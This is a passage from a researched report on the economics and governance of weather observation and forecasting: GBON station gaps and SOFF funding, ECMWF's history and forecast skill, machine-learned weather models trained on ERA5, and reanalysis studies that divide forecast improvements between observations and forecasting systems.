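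Most poor countries are far from doing this. The figures below come mainly from the *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) of the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), the UN fund that helps poorer countries meet the GBON standard. A separate check by the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS, 2026) covers climate stations in the Pacific.

| Countries | What the source counted | Result | Source |
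|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries and small island states | Required surface stations that report to the GBON standard | 9% | SOFF |
| Least developed countries and small island states | Required upper-air stations that report to the GBON standard | 13% | SOFF |
| Pacific islands | Surface stations that meet the GBON standard | About 10% | SOFF |
| 39 fragile and conflict-affected states | Surface stations reporting | 7 in total | SOFF |
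| 17 Pacific countries and territories | Monthly climate reports received, April 2025 to March 2026 | 246 of 480 (51%) | GCOS |

The two Pacific percentages differ so much because a climate station can satisfy GCOS with one report a month, while GBON requires one every hour. SOFF's percentages come from WMO's baseline, the starting point for measuring progress, so they may not reflect recent improvements. The two groups in the first rows make up more than a third of the world's countries.

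Between 2015 and early 2020, before GBON, the number of African radiosonde observations that reached global models fell by roughly half. According to WMO's *Closing the gap in observations*, Africa's surface stations are far sparser than the global standard, and many stations in the poorest countries are not operating or report only intermittently.

Another WMO account is more positive, crediting training by the organization's regional office with helping many African countries to pass the minimum GBON target. It reports that the number of registered stations rose by 77% in Burundi and 71% in Liberia. This is hard to reconcile with SOFF's figures unless the target counts stations that are registered but not transmitting data, since registering a station is much easier than keeping it transmitting. According to the same account, data often go unshared because many services are short of money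 and run a mix of manual and automatic stations from different suppliers, which makes it hard to collect the readings automatically.

### Paying for stations in poorer countries

Donors had been buying weather stations for developing countries for about three decades before GBON, but any increase in the data those countries shared generally did not last. Running costs are a large part of the reason. A station that launches weather balloons twice a day uses 730 instruments a year, and when a project pays for only the building and the first batch, the national weather service has to pay for the rest. The service has more urgent uses for its money at home, and other countries get most of the benefit from the balloons.

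SOFF, which opened in July 2022, tries to change this. It gives grants, not loans, and the grants can cover operation and maintenance. Repnik, its director, says this is justified because the required observations are a global public good. The fund works in three stages. First, an experienced weather service helps the country work out which stations it lacks. Finland advises Bhutan and Ethiopia, for example, and Nigeria advises Niger and Liberia. The fund then pays for building and repairing stations and for training staff. Finally, it makes continuing payments based on how many of the expected reports reach WMO's monitoring system, so the country earns money for the observations it shares.

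By April 2026, twelve funders had pledged $152.5 million, and SOFF had approved $126 million for investments in 23 countries. Spending has been slow. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts deposits at $133.4 million by the end of 2025. The agencies that carry out the work had received $88.7 million of this and reported spending $42.2 million. About two-thirds of that spending was transfers and grants to other bodies, so the amount that had produced working stations was probably even smaller. In Tanzania, the UN Development Programme had received $5.1 million of an approved $8.4 million and spent $1.2 million.

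Local conditions caused some of the delays. Workers in Solomon Islands had to clear unexploded munitions from the Second World War before building. In Mozambique, inspectors rejected a planned site because a 15-metre building cast a shadow over it. Floods damaged existing stations in Cabo Verde in August 2025, but two of the country's four planned GBON stations had begun transmitting by June 2026 (Inforpress, *Two weather stations in Cabo Verde are now transmitting real-time data*, 2026). Rwanda went from one compliant station to four. These gains are small compared with the number of missing stations.

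Donors are also tempted to leave the work to others. Norway has pledged $29.2 million, more than twice the $13.3 million from the United States, whose economy is far larger. Belgium, the Netherlands and Ireland have pledged between $20 million and $21.5 million each. Germany, the United Kingdom and China provide expert advisers but are not listed as funders, and France and Japan are not listed in either role.

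More than 100 countries have asked for support, and SOFF wants another $150 million by 2027. In February 2025 it postponed decisions on Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia for lack of money, then approved all three a year later. To raise money faster, SOFF has designed a bond. Investors would put up money at once, and donors would repay it through contributions spread over many years and tied to independently verified results. IISD, which reports on sustainable development policy, gives a target of $200 million by the end of 2026, enough to bring 30 countries up to the GBON standard. Repnik expected the first bond to launch at COP31, the UN climate conference in November 2026.

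At that conference, the convention's scientific advisory body discussed the state of the networks. UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3* (2026) expresses concern about "declining support" for long-term observations, especially those from instruments on the ground and at sea. It encourages rich countries to give SOFF more money, without specifying an amount, and encourages SOFF to consider covering the oceans and more developing countries. Pardikar's *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (2026) reports that the United States had not paid its WMO contributions for 2025 and 2026, a total of 30.1 million Swiss francs. Members run the stations, so the unpaid contributions mainly threaten the coordination, standards and monitoring that WMO provides.

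### What the missing observations are worth

When WMO (2021) announced GBON, it cited an analysis it had done with the World Bank and the Met Office. The analysis found that every dollar spent closing the gaps in the network could bring at least $26 in social and economic benefits.

The analysts first estimated that weather forecasts bring the world benefits of at least $162 billion a year in areas such as disaster management, farming, energy and transport. They then used forecasting centres' statistics on how much each kind of observation reduces forecast errors to estimate the share that depends on surface-based observations, which here means all observations not made from space, including those from balloons. From this, they estimated that a complete GBON would add more than $5 billion a year. At the ratio of 26 to 1, that implies a cost of just under $200 million a year.

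The starting total is uncertain because nobody can observe what farmers and airlines would have lost without forecasts. Turning smaller forecast errors into money is even harder. A forecast with 1% less error need not save 1% more, since a warning has value only if it changes what somebody does. Many of the countries with the largest gaps also have the weakest warning systems. The average return is also a poor guide to the value of any particular station, since the first balloon station in an empty region is probably worth much more than the tenth. WMO was a partner in the analysis while it was asking governments to fund the network.

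Still, the investment would pay for itself even if the benefits were overstated tenfold. The estimate is good enough to support spending more on observations, but too rough to decide how much more, or where. One would also expect such a high return from a public good that countries undersupply. If Tanzania received most of the benefit from its own balloons, it would have a much stronger reason to launch them without outside help.

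### Data from private companies

The policies described so far assume that governments own the instruments, but governments increasingly also buy observations from companies. Some companies sell radio occultation data, which small satellites collect by receiving signals from GPS and other navigation satellites after they pass through the atmosphere. The air bends the signals by an amount that depends on its temperature and humidity, so measuring the bending provides information about both at different heights. PlanetiQ (2026), an American company that sells such data, announced its second satellite launch of the month in October 2026. EconoTimes' *PlanetiQ's GNOMES-11 Enters a 52.99-Degree Orbit for Weather Data* (2026) reports that a contract with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the parent agency of the US weather service, called for deliveries to begin on 1 December.

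Private sellers revive the problem of the 1990s, because a company needs a return on its satellites and can't sell data that its first customer gives away. Suppose it could sell the same data to ten weather services for $3 million each. If one service wants the right to share the data with the other nine, the company could lose $27 million in sales, so it may ask for close to $30 million. A single service will usually buy the cheaper licence and keep the data to itself.

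Under WMO guidelines, members that buy core data should make sure the licence allows free international exchange. For other purchases, WMO encourages members to consult each other first and to consider splitting the cost of a licence that covers everyone. In the example, the ten services could each pay $3 million, as before, and let the rest of the world use the data too. But each would be tempted to stay out and let the other nine pay, just as a country is tempted to leave weather balloons to its neighbours.

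The rules also have a gap that lets a government buy satellite data that aren't classed as core under a restrictive licence. Satellite data become core only when the operators have agreed and WMO has listed them in its regulations. Other countries would still benefit if the buyer published the forecasts it made with the data, as the United States does. But their forecasting centres couldn't use the observations in their own analyses, and if the purchase replaced a public satellite, they would have fewer observations than before.

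## The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts

A rich country can turn shared observations into forecasts by itself, but ECMWF's members chose to do it together. Other centres receive largely the same observations and publish comparable scores, so comparing their results with ECMWF's is a rough test of whether pooling the processing adds anything beyond sharing the data.

### A proposal from governments

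The initiative for ECMWF came from governments, whereas weather services usually draw up their own plans and then ask their governments for money. According to ECMWF's *Meteorology is international*, officials of the then six-member European Economic Community concluded in 1967 that European countries could no longer develop technology separately. That October, ministers asked a working group to look for ways to cooperate in six fields, including meteorology. By the end of the year, the group had a proposal for a European meteorological computing centre.

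A study group under Heinz Reiser delivered a detailed plan in August 1971, with an estimate of costs and benefits. The group assumed that the centre's six-day forecasts would be about as good as the best two-day forecasts then available in western Europe. Little research had been published on what such forecasts would be worth, so the group held 156 interviews in 15 countries with people in weather-sensitive work such as farming, construction, transport and power supply. From these it estimated a gain of 200 million units of account a year, or about £87 million at the time. The centre would cost nearly 20 million units to set up over five years and then 7.5 million a year to run.

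The benefit was therefore more than 25 times the running cost, although ECMWF gave the ratio as 20 to 1 in an article for its fortieth anniversary. The assumptions matter more than this difference, because the people interviewed were guessing how they would use forecasts that didn't exist yet. Forecasts later improved by a day per decade, and at that rate the assumed gain of four days would take about 40 years.

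The ratio doesn't show that countries had to pool their efforts, either. Spread evenly over 15 countries, 200 million units is about 13 million each, so an average country would have come out ahead even if it had paid for the whole centre itself. But pooling would still have made sense if the true benefit was only a fifth of the estimate. An average country would then have gained less than 3 million units, too little to justify spending 7.5 million on its own centre, while a joint centre would still have returned more than five times its running cost.

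Ministers confirmed the plan in November 1971, and the participating states signed a convention on 11 October 1973. It came into force on 1 November 1975, after 13 countries had ratified it. The convention made ECMWF independent of the Community, and the countries that ratified it included Austria, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, which were not Community members. Several countries bid to host the centre, and Britain won with a site near the University of Reading and the Met Office.

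ECMWF's *History* dates the first real-time forecasts to June 1979 and regular operations to 1 August 1979, nearly 12 years after the ministers' request. For the first year the centre issued forecasts only five days a week.

### Money, votes and computer time

ECMWF now has 23 member states and 12 co-operating states, which have agreements with the centre but are not full members. According to ECMWF's *Member States*, each country's contribution depends on its gross national income, so Germany pays far more than Iceland. In 2023 these contributions came to £62.5 million (ECMWF, 2024). Outside organizations provided £71.2 million, and sales of data and products brought in just under £13.7 million. ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account for 2024* report total operating revenue of £189.2 million for that year.

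The states thus provided only about 42% of the 2023 income from these three sources. ECMWF does much of its other work for the European Union, running services that monitor the climate and air quality, so its total budget is a poor measure of what its members spend on weather forecasts.

The member states govern the centre through a Council, which committees advise on finance, policy, technical matters and science. Co-operating states have their own advisory committee. For most of 2025 the Council's president was Penny Endersby, chief executive of the Met Office, and her deputy was the head of the Norwegian weather service. The people who oversee ECMWF therefore include its main users, some of whom also run rival forecasts.

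Changing the rules can be slow. The original convention did not allow new members that hadn't helped to draft it. ECMWF's *Governance* records that the Council voted unanimously in April 2005 to change this, but the amendments came into force only in June 2010. Iceland, Slovenia, Serbia, Croatia and Estonia have joined since. The amendments also added monitoring of the Earth system to ECMWF's mission, and allowed optional programmes for work that only some members want.

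Members get computing time and training for their money, as well as forecasts. According to ECMWF (2022), a quarter of the centre's computing resources goes to members for their own work, a quarter to daily operations and half to ECMWF's research. National services also feed ECMWF's global forecasts into their own limited-area models, which calculate the weather over one region in finer detail. Nearly 2,000 people from member and co-operating states attended ECMWF's training courses in 2025. After an earthquake damaged the headquarters of Croatia's weather service in 2020, a backup system was running within days on a computing cloud that ECMWF shares with EUMETSAT, Europe's weather satellite agency.

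### Research next to the daily forecast

ECMWF is both a research institute and a round-the-clock forecasting service, according to WMO's *ECMWF is a cornerstone of the global prediction system* (2025). Its 578 staff work in Reading, Bonn and Bologna. Running a forecasting service gives its researchers a steady supply of failures to study. ECMWF's *Fifty years of meeting users’ needs* describes a forecast review every weekday and a weekly discussion open to the whole organization. National forecasters have also reported on forecast quality every year since 1980.

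ECMWF developed the Extreme Forecast Index after two destructive storms in 1999. The index compares the current ensemble with forecasts that the same model makes for the past 20 years, and shows where the new forecast is unusually severe for that location. A wind that is ordinary in Shetland can bring down trees in Paris, so forecasters find the index more useful than a fixed threshold.

Before ECMWF changes its forecasting system, researchers run the new version on past cases and compare its errors with those of the old one. Simmons (2003), in *Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction*, listed the ten changes since late 1997 that had improved one-day forecasts most. In the trials, these changes reduced the typical error of the 500 hPa height by a total of 5.3 m in the northern hemisphere and 9.9 m in the southern. The errors of the real forecasts fell by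 about as much, which is good evidence that the changes caused the improvement, rather than a run of easily forecast weather. But several of the changes also brought in new satellite data, so the list doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better research and how much from better observations.

### How the centres compare scores

A centre could make its forecasts look good by choosing a favourable region, season or formula, so WMO sets a standard procedure for scoring forecasts. Each centre calculates the same scores for its own forecasts and exchanges them with the other centres every month. The exchanged scores that Simmons had go back to January 1989. In 2011 WMO's congress approved a lead centre for this work and gave ECMWF the role, according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*.

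For surface weather forecasts, each centre submits one monthly file for each quantity, such as temperature. ECMWF lists Melbourne, Montreal, New Delhi, Offenbach, Exeter, Washington, Toulouse, Tokyo, Seoul and Moscow among the centres taking part. According to WMO's *Forecast Verifications*, the aim is to help users choose between forecasts and help centres find what to improve.

Scoring each centre's forecasts against its own analysis can distort the ranking, especially in the tropics, where a smoother forecast scored against a smoother analysis can have a smaller error without being better. Haiden and colleagues found that ECMWF did not lead in two-day forecasts of tropical winds at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, when each centre used its own analysis. When forecasts were scored against radiosonde measurements, ECMWF had the smallest overall error in the tropics.

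The arrangement for ocean waves is stricter. ECMWF collects the other centres' forecasts and scores them all against buoy measurements. ECMWF competes with these centres, but the measurements don't come from any of the wave models.

### Half a day ahead with much the same data

Simmons compared ECMWF's forecasts with the Met Office's for the winter of 2002/03. In the northern hemisphere, an ECMWF forecast that was already 12 hours old was about as accurate as a new one from the Met Office, so ECMWF's better processing improved accuracy roughly as much as the latest half-day of observations. ECMWF's lead was larger in the southern hemisphere.

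ECMWF waited several hours longer for late reports before starting its final analysis, which could have contributed to the gap. Simmons checked this with ECMWF forecasts that had started earlier, and concluded that differences between the forecasting systems were the main cause. He didn't say how much of the gap the later cut-off explained.

In the comparison, errors grew at nearly the same rate in ECMWF's and the Met Office's forecasts, but ECMWF's were smaller from the start, so its lead came mostly from a better analysis. ECMWF was then using the 12-hour method it had introduced in 1997, while the Met Office was using an older one that treats each batch of observations as if they were all made at the same moment. But the newer method wasn't enough by itself. Météo-France, the French weather service, also used it, but the two national centres closest to ECMWF in accuracy, the Met Office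 and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, did not.

The two centres used much the same data, so they would have made similar mistakes if faulty observations had caused most of the errors. Simmons found that their errors had a correlation of about 0.5 after the second day and less than that before it. Even unrelated forecasts would produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the two forecasts, F and G, and the real weather, W, vary independently around the seasonal average, each with variance v. The errors are F − W and G − W. Each has a variance of 2v, and they share only W, so their covariance is v and their correlation is v/2v = 0.5. The centres were therefore drawing substantially different conclusions from the data.

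Their analyses were also becoming more alike. The typical difference between them in 500 hPa height over the northern hemisphere fell from 14.1 m in the winter of 1997/98 to 7.8 m five years later. Over the southern hemisphere, it fell from 29.7 m in the winter of 1998 to 10.7 m in the winter of 2003.

In the latest comparison, Haiden and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model leads other centres by about a third of a day, or eight hours. At a gain of a day per decade, that is a little over three years of progress. They measured how long forecasts for the northern hemisphere keep an anomaly correlation above 86%. Simmons used a different score and covered fewer centres and only one season, so the two figures don't show that the lead has shrunk. Haiden and Chevallier report that it grew after the November 2024 upgrade.

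ECMWF doesn't lead at everything, though. The table gives results from Haiden and colleagues.

| Forecast | Short range | Several days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale pattern outside the tropics | The German weather service has slightly smaller one-day errors for some quantities | ECMWF leads |
| Temperature near the ground, ensemble | The German weather service leads and ECMWF is second | ECMWF leads |
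| Precipitation, single forecast | ECMWF leads from day 2 | ECMWF leads |
| Precipitation, ensemble | ECMWF appears weaker than some other centres | ECMWF leads from day 5 |

The ensemble results are less certain because other centres supply those forecasts to a shared archive on a coarser grid. The centres may also prepare the forecasts differently, which could affect the short-range scores in particular.

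### Whether pooling explains the lead

The main reason to doubt that pooled processing matters much is that the Met Office, the German weather service and the US centre all produce good global forecasts without a joint institution. If ECMWF closed, its users, including small members such as Estonia, could switch to one of these centres and lose about eight hours of forecast range. Forecasts have gained about four days of range over four decades.

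That comparison probably understates ECMWF's contribution, because its rivals have learned from it. National services send staff to its courses, use its computers and read its research. If this helped the Met Office improve, it also narrowed the gap between the two. ECMWF also gets ideas and data from national services. Its *Newsletter No. 184* (2025) credits the German weather service with progress on using visible-light satellite images, and the Dutch service and the Met Office with processing wind data from aircraft. Because of this exchange, a direct comparison can't show how good national forecasts would be if ECMWF had never existed.

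Money and talent may also explain the lead. ECMWF can draw on the budgets of 35 countries and recruits staff from about as many. This is only partly a rival explanation, because raising more money and hiring from more places are two of the ways pooling is supposed to work. A single government could get the same result if it were willing to pay. The United States could afford a centre of ECMWF's size, yet its global forecasts are behind ECMWF's, so national wealth is evidently not enough. However, each country's spending on global forecasting is hard to separate from the rest of its weather budget.

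ECMWF's ability to specialize may matter more. A national service has to issue tomorrow's storm warnings and brief tonight's pilots, so it can't wait long for late data. Simmons notes that the needs of short-range forecasting have traditionally determined the cut-off time for data. ECMWF can concentrate on the range from a few days to two weeks because its members handle the rest. Its results fit this explanation, since its lead is clearest in forecasts several days ahead and weakest for surface weather on the first day. A large country could set up a specialized centre too, but pooling gave mostly small and medium-sized countries one that few of them would have built alone.

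Judging by this comparison, pooled processing has probably given ECMWF's users only a few hours of extra forecast range. It has also helped other centres, though nobody can measure well by how much. Any well-funded centre that receives the world's observations can achieve most of the skill of a modern forecast.

### ERA5 and the models trained on it

ECMWF also produces reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather. A reanalysis needs decades of observations, many of them held in other countries' archives. For ERA-40, an earlier reanalysis covering 1957 to 2002, most of the older observations came from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States. EUMETSAT reprocessed satellite winds, the Met Office and the US forecasting centre supplied sea temperatures, the European Commission provided money, and the computer company Fujitsu helped with computing.

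ECMWF made its reanalyses mainly for studying and monitoring the climate, but the current one, ERA5, also suits machine learning. It gives the hourly state of the whole atmosphere in one format, with no gaps, and anyone can download it. Raw observations are much harder to learn from because they are scattered, contain errors and come from instruments that keep changing.

A typical machine-learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at, say, midnight and predicts the state at 6 a.m. During training, a computer compares this prediction with the ERA5 state for 6 a.m. and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over decades of weather, such as the about 57,000 six-hourly states from 1979 to 2017. To forecast five days ahead, the trained model takes 20 steps, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

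Nvidia's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, all machine-learned weather models trained on ERA5, appeared in 2022 and 2023. None of these companies had a national weather service's network of stations or its decades of archived observations. ECMWF began running machine-learned forecasts itself in 2023, alongside its physics-based ones.

Haiden and colleagues found that the machine-learned models, except Pangu-Weather, were about a third of a day ahead of ECMWF's physics-based model, roughly the same as that model's lead over other centres. Pangu-Weather had fallen slightly behind the physics-based model by 2025. GraphCast scored about the same as ECMWF's own machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The committee of members' representatives that reviews ECMWF's forecasts also judged AIFS to be similar to several other machine-learned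 models.

Once the data were public, building a leading model therefore didn't require a pooled institution. The companies did need data that such an institution had produced, both during and after training. The models that Haiden and colleagues compared start each forecast from ECMWF's latest analysis, and their lead tends to shrink unless somebody retrains them on more recent analyses. ECMWF is working on models that forecast directly from observations, which would remove the need for an analysis but not for the observations.

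AIFS gained an ensemble version of 51 forecasts in July 2025. It improves on the physics-based ensemble by up to 20% for some measures, including surface temperature. Its precipitation forecasts are about 10% better several days ahead, which is equivalent to half a day to a day of extra range. It also predicts tropical cyclone tracks better, but underestimates the storms' strength. Its grid spacing is 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model, so it shows less local detail. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts and for the links between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system.

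The new models need much less computing power, and ECMWF estimates that they use up to 1,000 times less energy. This could let weather services without a supercomputer run global forecasts themselves. Malawi is testing a system called Forecast in a Box, which ECMWF developed with the Norwegian weather service. Malawi would still depend on another institution for the analysis, so its forecasts would be limited by access to good starting data rather than by computing power.

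### Free forecasts and paying members

In October 2025 ECMWF opened its whole catalogue of real-time data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they credit ECMWF. This puts some income at risk, since sales of data and products made up about 9% of the income from the three sources in 2023.

Openly licensed data still has to be delivered to users. In 2025 users downloaded 9.6 petabytes from ECMWF's free portal, while its main delivery service sent 19.8 petabytes of high-resolution forecasts to member states, co-operating states and other users. Two months after the catalogue opened, WMO still expected more real-time fields in 2026. ECMWF also provides special forecast datasets to 61 countries through SOFF.

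Members now pay for forecasts that everyone else can use for free. A government that left ECMWF could keep using the forecasts, but it would lose its Council seat and its share of the computer time, and with them its influence over the centre's future work. For a large member with its own forecasting research, these benefits may be worth the contribution. A small member has less use for the computer time, but it also pays much less.

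## Old observations rerun through newer forecasting systems

ECMWF's lead over other centres shows what better processing adds when every centre has much the same observations. Over several decades, though, observations and processing improved together, so the lead doesn't show how much each contributed. Meteorologists can partly separate the two by running old observations through a newer forecasting system, which here means the model, the data assimilation and the software that checks reports for errors.

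A reanalysis supplies the starting points. Since its system stays the same, forecasts started from it for 1960 and 1990 can differ in accuracy only because the observations differ or because the weather was easier to predict in one of those years. Averaging over several years reduces the effect of the weather. Researchers can also compare the rerun for 1960 with the forecasts a centre issued that year. Both use mostly the same observations, so most of the difference comes from the newer system.

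### Northern observations from the 1950s

In the 1990s, the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) reran observations from 1948 to 1998 through the system it had put into daily use in January 1995, on a coarser grid of about 210 km. It started an eight-day forecast from every fifth day. Kistler, Kalnay and colleagues (1999) found that the northern-hemisphere forecasts improved steadily from 1948 to 1957, while countries were building up their balloon networks, and then levelled off until 1972. Five-day forecasts from mid-1950s observations reached an anomaly correlation of 60%, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, which the forecasts NCEP issued at the time did not reach until the mid-1980s.

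Kistler and colleagues compared the reruns for 1957–67 with those for 1987–97 and found that observations made thirty years later improved the forecasts surprisingly little. Northern Hemisphere forecasts stayed above 60% for only about 12 hours longer in the later decade.

ECMWF's ERA-40 reanalysis repeated the exercise with a system from about 2001. Simmons found that northern forecasts stayed useful for close to six days or more in every year he examined, starting with 1958. The reruns for the earliest years were considerably more accurate than the forecasts ECMWF issued in 1980, even though by 1980 the centre had satellite soundings and many more reports from aircraft and buoys. For 2001, the forecasts ECMWF issued were much better than the reruns. The issued forecasts used a grid of about 40 km and the 12-hour assimilation method, while the reruns used a grid of about 125 km and an older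 method. Simmons concluded that improvements in models and data assimilation since 1980 had done more for northern forecasts than improvements in observations.

The small gain from observations is a net figure, because part of the northern network shrank. ERA-40 had 45,478 balloon soundings for March 1958 but 36,312 for March 1997, a fall of 20%. In 1958 weather ships at fixed positions launched balloons across the North Atlantic. By 1997 that coverage had gone, and far fewer soundings came from the former Soviet Union. Aircraft, buoys and satellites more than made up for the loss, so they must have contributed more than the net gain.

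### The jump in the southern hemisphere

The southern results are very different. Simmons looked at Australia and New Zealand, where there were enough observations throughout the period to check the forecasts. The rerun forecasts there were poor in the 1950s and 1960s and improved a little in the mid-1970s, when the first satellite temperature soundings became available. They then jumped in quality at the end of 1978, as countries deployed their equipment for the Global Weather Experiment. The model and the assimilation method were the same before and after the jump, so the new observations almost certainly caused it.

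Even a much newer system, the 2016 one used for ERA5, couldn't make up for missing measurements. *The ERA5 Global Reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes forecast skill in the Northern Hemisphere as "rather robust" back to 1957–58 and lower before that, but reports a "dramatic collapse" in the Southern Hemisphere before the satellite era.

Early scores for the Southern Hemisphere are also misleading, because researchers usually check a forecast against an analysis from the same system. Where there are no observations, data assimilation has nothing to correct the previous short forecast with, so that forecast becomes the analysis. With no observations anywhere, every forecast would get a perfect score. Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude (2005), in *Global observations and forecast skill*, attribute an odd result in NCEP's reruns to this effect: southern forecasts appeared more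 accurate in the 1950s than 20 years later. They add that forecasts have probably improved more than the published scores indicate, since the older forecasts had an easier test.

Kistler and colleagues tried to correct for this. In their uncorrected figures, the useful range of southern forecasts grew by one day between 1957–67 and 1987–97. They then reran 1979 without satellite data and checked those forecasts against the analysis that included the satellite data. Applying the difference to the earlier decade shortened its useful range by about 2.5 days, which raises the southern gain to about 3.5 days, compared with half a day in the north.

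### Imitating older networks with modern data

Different weather and incomplete archives complicate comparisons between decades. Bengtsson and colleagues avoided both problems by taking the observations from two winters, 1990/91 and 2000/01, and the summer of 2000, and deleting some of them to imitate older networks, so that every network was tested on the same weather. For each network they made new analyses with the ERA-40 system and ran 360 seven-day forecasts per season, one every six hours. They checked all the forecasts against the analysis that used the full set of observations. Otherwise, forecasts from a sparse network could have scored well just by matching an analysis made from the same sparse observations.

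The table shows their results for the 500 hPa height in the winter of 1990/91. Hours lost are relative to forecasts from the full set.

| Observations kept | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, balloons and aircraft, as in 1950–79 | About 6 hours lost | Starting error as large as a normal forecast's after 3.5 days |
| Satellites and surface pressure | About 24 hours lost | About 12 hours lost |
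| Surface only, as before 1945–50 | Starting error as large as a normal forecast's after 6 days | No better than the average for the season, even at the start |

Removing the satellites made almost no difference to forecasts for Europe. Around Australia and New Zealand, forecasts with and without satellites started out equally accurate, because the region has its own balloon stations. But four-day forecasts with satellites were as good as three-day forecasts without them, because the weather reaching the region by the fourth day had come from the ocean, where there were few other measurements. In the tropics, a few balloon stations improved wind forecasts as much as all the satellites together.

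The northern loss of 6 hours is half the 12 hours that Kistler and colleagues found between the two decades. The two figures are compatible because the 12 hours include the effect of every change in the network. The 6 hours include only the effect of satellites, since the imitation of the 1950–79 network kept the aircraft reports and more accurate balloon instruments of the 1990s.

The surface-only results help explain why better observations can account for so little of the northern gain, even though forecasts depend heavily on observations. Without upper-air measurements, a forecast starts out as wrong as a normal one is after six days. The northern hemisphere already had a good balloon network by 1958, so the large benefit of these measurements came before most of the improvement that the reruns measure. If the network had never existed, or if countries had stopped exchanging its reports,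 better models would have had little data to work with.

### Attributions for the satellite era

Later studies of ECMWF's forecasts give a similar ranking for the years since 1979. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, divided three decades of progress with the help of a simple equation for how forecast errors grow. Edward Lorenz introduced it in 1982, and later researchers extended it to allow for faults in the model. It can be written as

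dE/dt = (αE + β)(1 − E/E∞)

Here E is the typical error at time t, α is the rate at which existing errors grow, β is the new error the model keeps adding, and E∞ is the level at which errors stop growing. Suppose the one-day error falls from 20 m to 12 m over ten years. The analysis has improved if the fitted curve now starts lower but climbs as before, whereas the model has improved if the curve starts at the same point but β has fallen.

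A better analysis can come from better observations or from better use of them, so Källén and Magnusson also looked at forecasts from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis whose system dates from 2006. They attributed most of the reduction in error to model improvements, a large part to better starting conditions around 2000, and less to new observations. They warn that all their ERA-Interim forecasts come from the satellite era and that they studied only the middle levels of the atmosphere outside the tropics. Their result therefore doesn't cover the southern jump of 1978–79.

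Thorpe and colleagues (2013) report in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* that the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's six-day northern forecasts rose by about 7.5 percentage points per decade from 2001. In ERA-Interim it rose by about 1.5 points per decade, which they attribute to better observations. On these figures, better observations account for about a fifth of the gain.

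Comparing against the fixed system also controls for changes in how predictable the weather is. ECMWF's score stopped rising for about three years from the end of 2009, even though each new version of its system had tested better than the last. ERA-Interim's score started this period unusually high and then fell, so the weather had become harder to predict. Relative to ERA-Interim, ECMWF's forecasts were still improving.

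Comparing the two reanalyses gives a rough test of the forecasting system alone. Hersbach and colleagues report that forecasts started from ERA5 are up to a day better than those started from ERA-Interim for the same dates. ERA5's system is ten years newer, and the difference is about as large as the total improvement in real forecasts over a decade. But some of the difference comes from ERA5's more complete and better-prepared observations.

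A fixed system can undervalue new observations, because it can use only the instruments its designers planned for. Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* lists several recent satellite instruments among ERA5's advantages over ERA-Interim. If ERA-Interim can't use an instrument, its forecasts don't benefit from it, and the real gain from that instrument is credited to better systems. NCEP's rerun had a different bias, which made the oldest observations look less useful than they were. Its settings suited the accurate short forecasts of the 1990s, so for the years before 1958 it gave too much weight to the short forecast and too little to the observations.

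### A division of credit in hours

The northern figures are complete enough for a rough calculation. Bengtsson and colleagues, using NCEP's reruns, estimate that modern systems add about two days of useful forecast for 1950–70. In Kistler and colleagues' comparison of decades, the newer observations add another 12 hours. The table shows the gain over the forecasts made at the time.

| | Observations from about 1960 | Observations from about 1990 |
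|---|---|---|
| System of about 1960 | 0 hours | Not tested |
| System of 1995 | 48 hours | 60 hours |

The total gain is 60 hours, of which 48 (80%) came from the newer system and 12 (20%) from the newer observations. The inputs are rounded and cover slightly different years. If the true figures were 36 hours for the system and 18 for the observations, the observations' share would rise to a third. Thorpe and colleagues also put that share at a fifth, but for a different period, so the match is partly coincidence.

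The split also depends on which change is counted first. The empty cell matters here because a system from 1960 could not use satellite soundings. Suppose it would have gained only 4 hours from the observations of 1990. Counting the observations first would then credit them with 4 hours and the newer system with the other 56. The total is the same, but 8 hours have moved from the observations to the system. Those 8 hours required both the satellites and a system that could use them, so there is no correct way to assign them to either.

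NCEP's forecasts improved markedly in 1996 and 1997. Kistler and colleagues think the main reason was a new way of using radiation measurements from a type of satellite instrument that had been flying since 1979. A calculation like the one above would attribute the improvement to the system, although it was impossible without the satellites. Simmons and Hollingsworth point to a similar change at ECMWF, where satellite data helped Northern Hemisphere forecasts considerably more in experiments reported in 2001 than in those reported in 1997.

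Nobody can do the same calculation for the south with much confidence, because the early scores are so unreliable. Taken at face value, the scores give a corrected southern gain from newer observations of about 84 hours, compared with 12 hours in the north.

 

### Forecasts that were possible but that nobody could make

One of the worst storms in US history hit the northeast on 25–27 November 1950, with floods, wind damage and record snowfall. Forecasters at the time missed it even at short range. NCEP's reruns happened to include a forecast starting on 22 November. Four days ahead, it predicted a strong storm developing near the East Coast, with slightly wrong depth and position, and its anomaly correlation for the whole hemisphere was 0.76. The rerun used observations from 1950, but nobody then had the model or computer to use them.

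Simmons drew the same conclusion for the northern hemisphere as a whole. He wrote that a lack of modern techniques and computing power had apparently held back forecasts forty years earlier more than a lack of modern observations had. He limited this conclusion to large-scale weather more than a day or two ahead. Satellite pictures and radar can matter much more for severe weather at short range.

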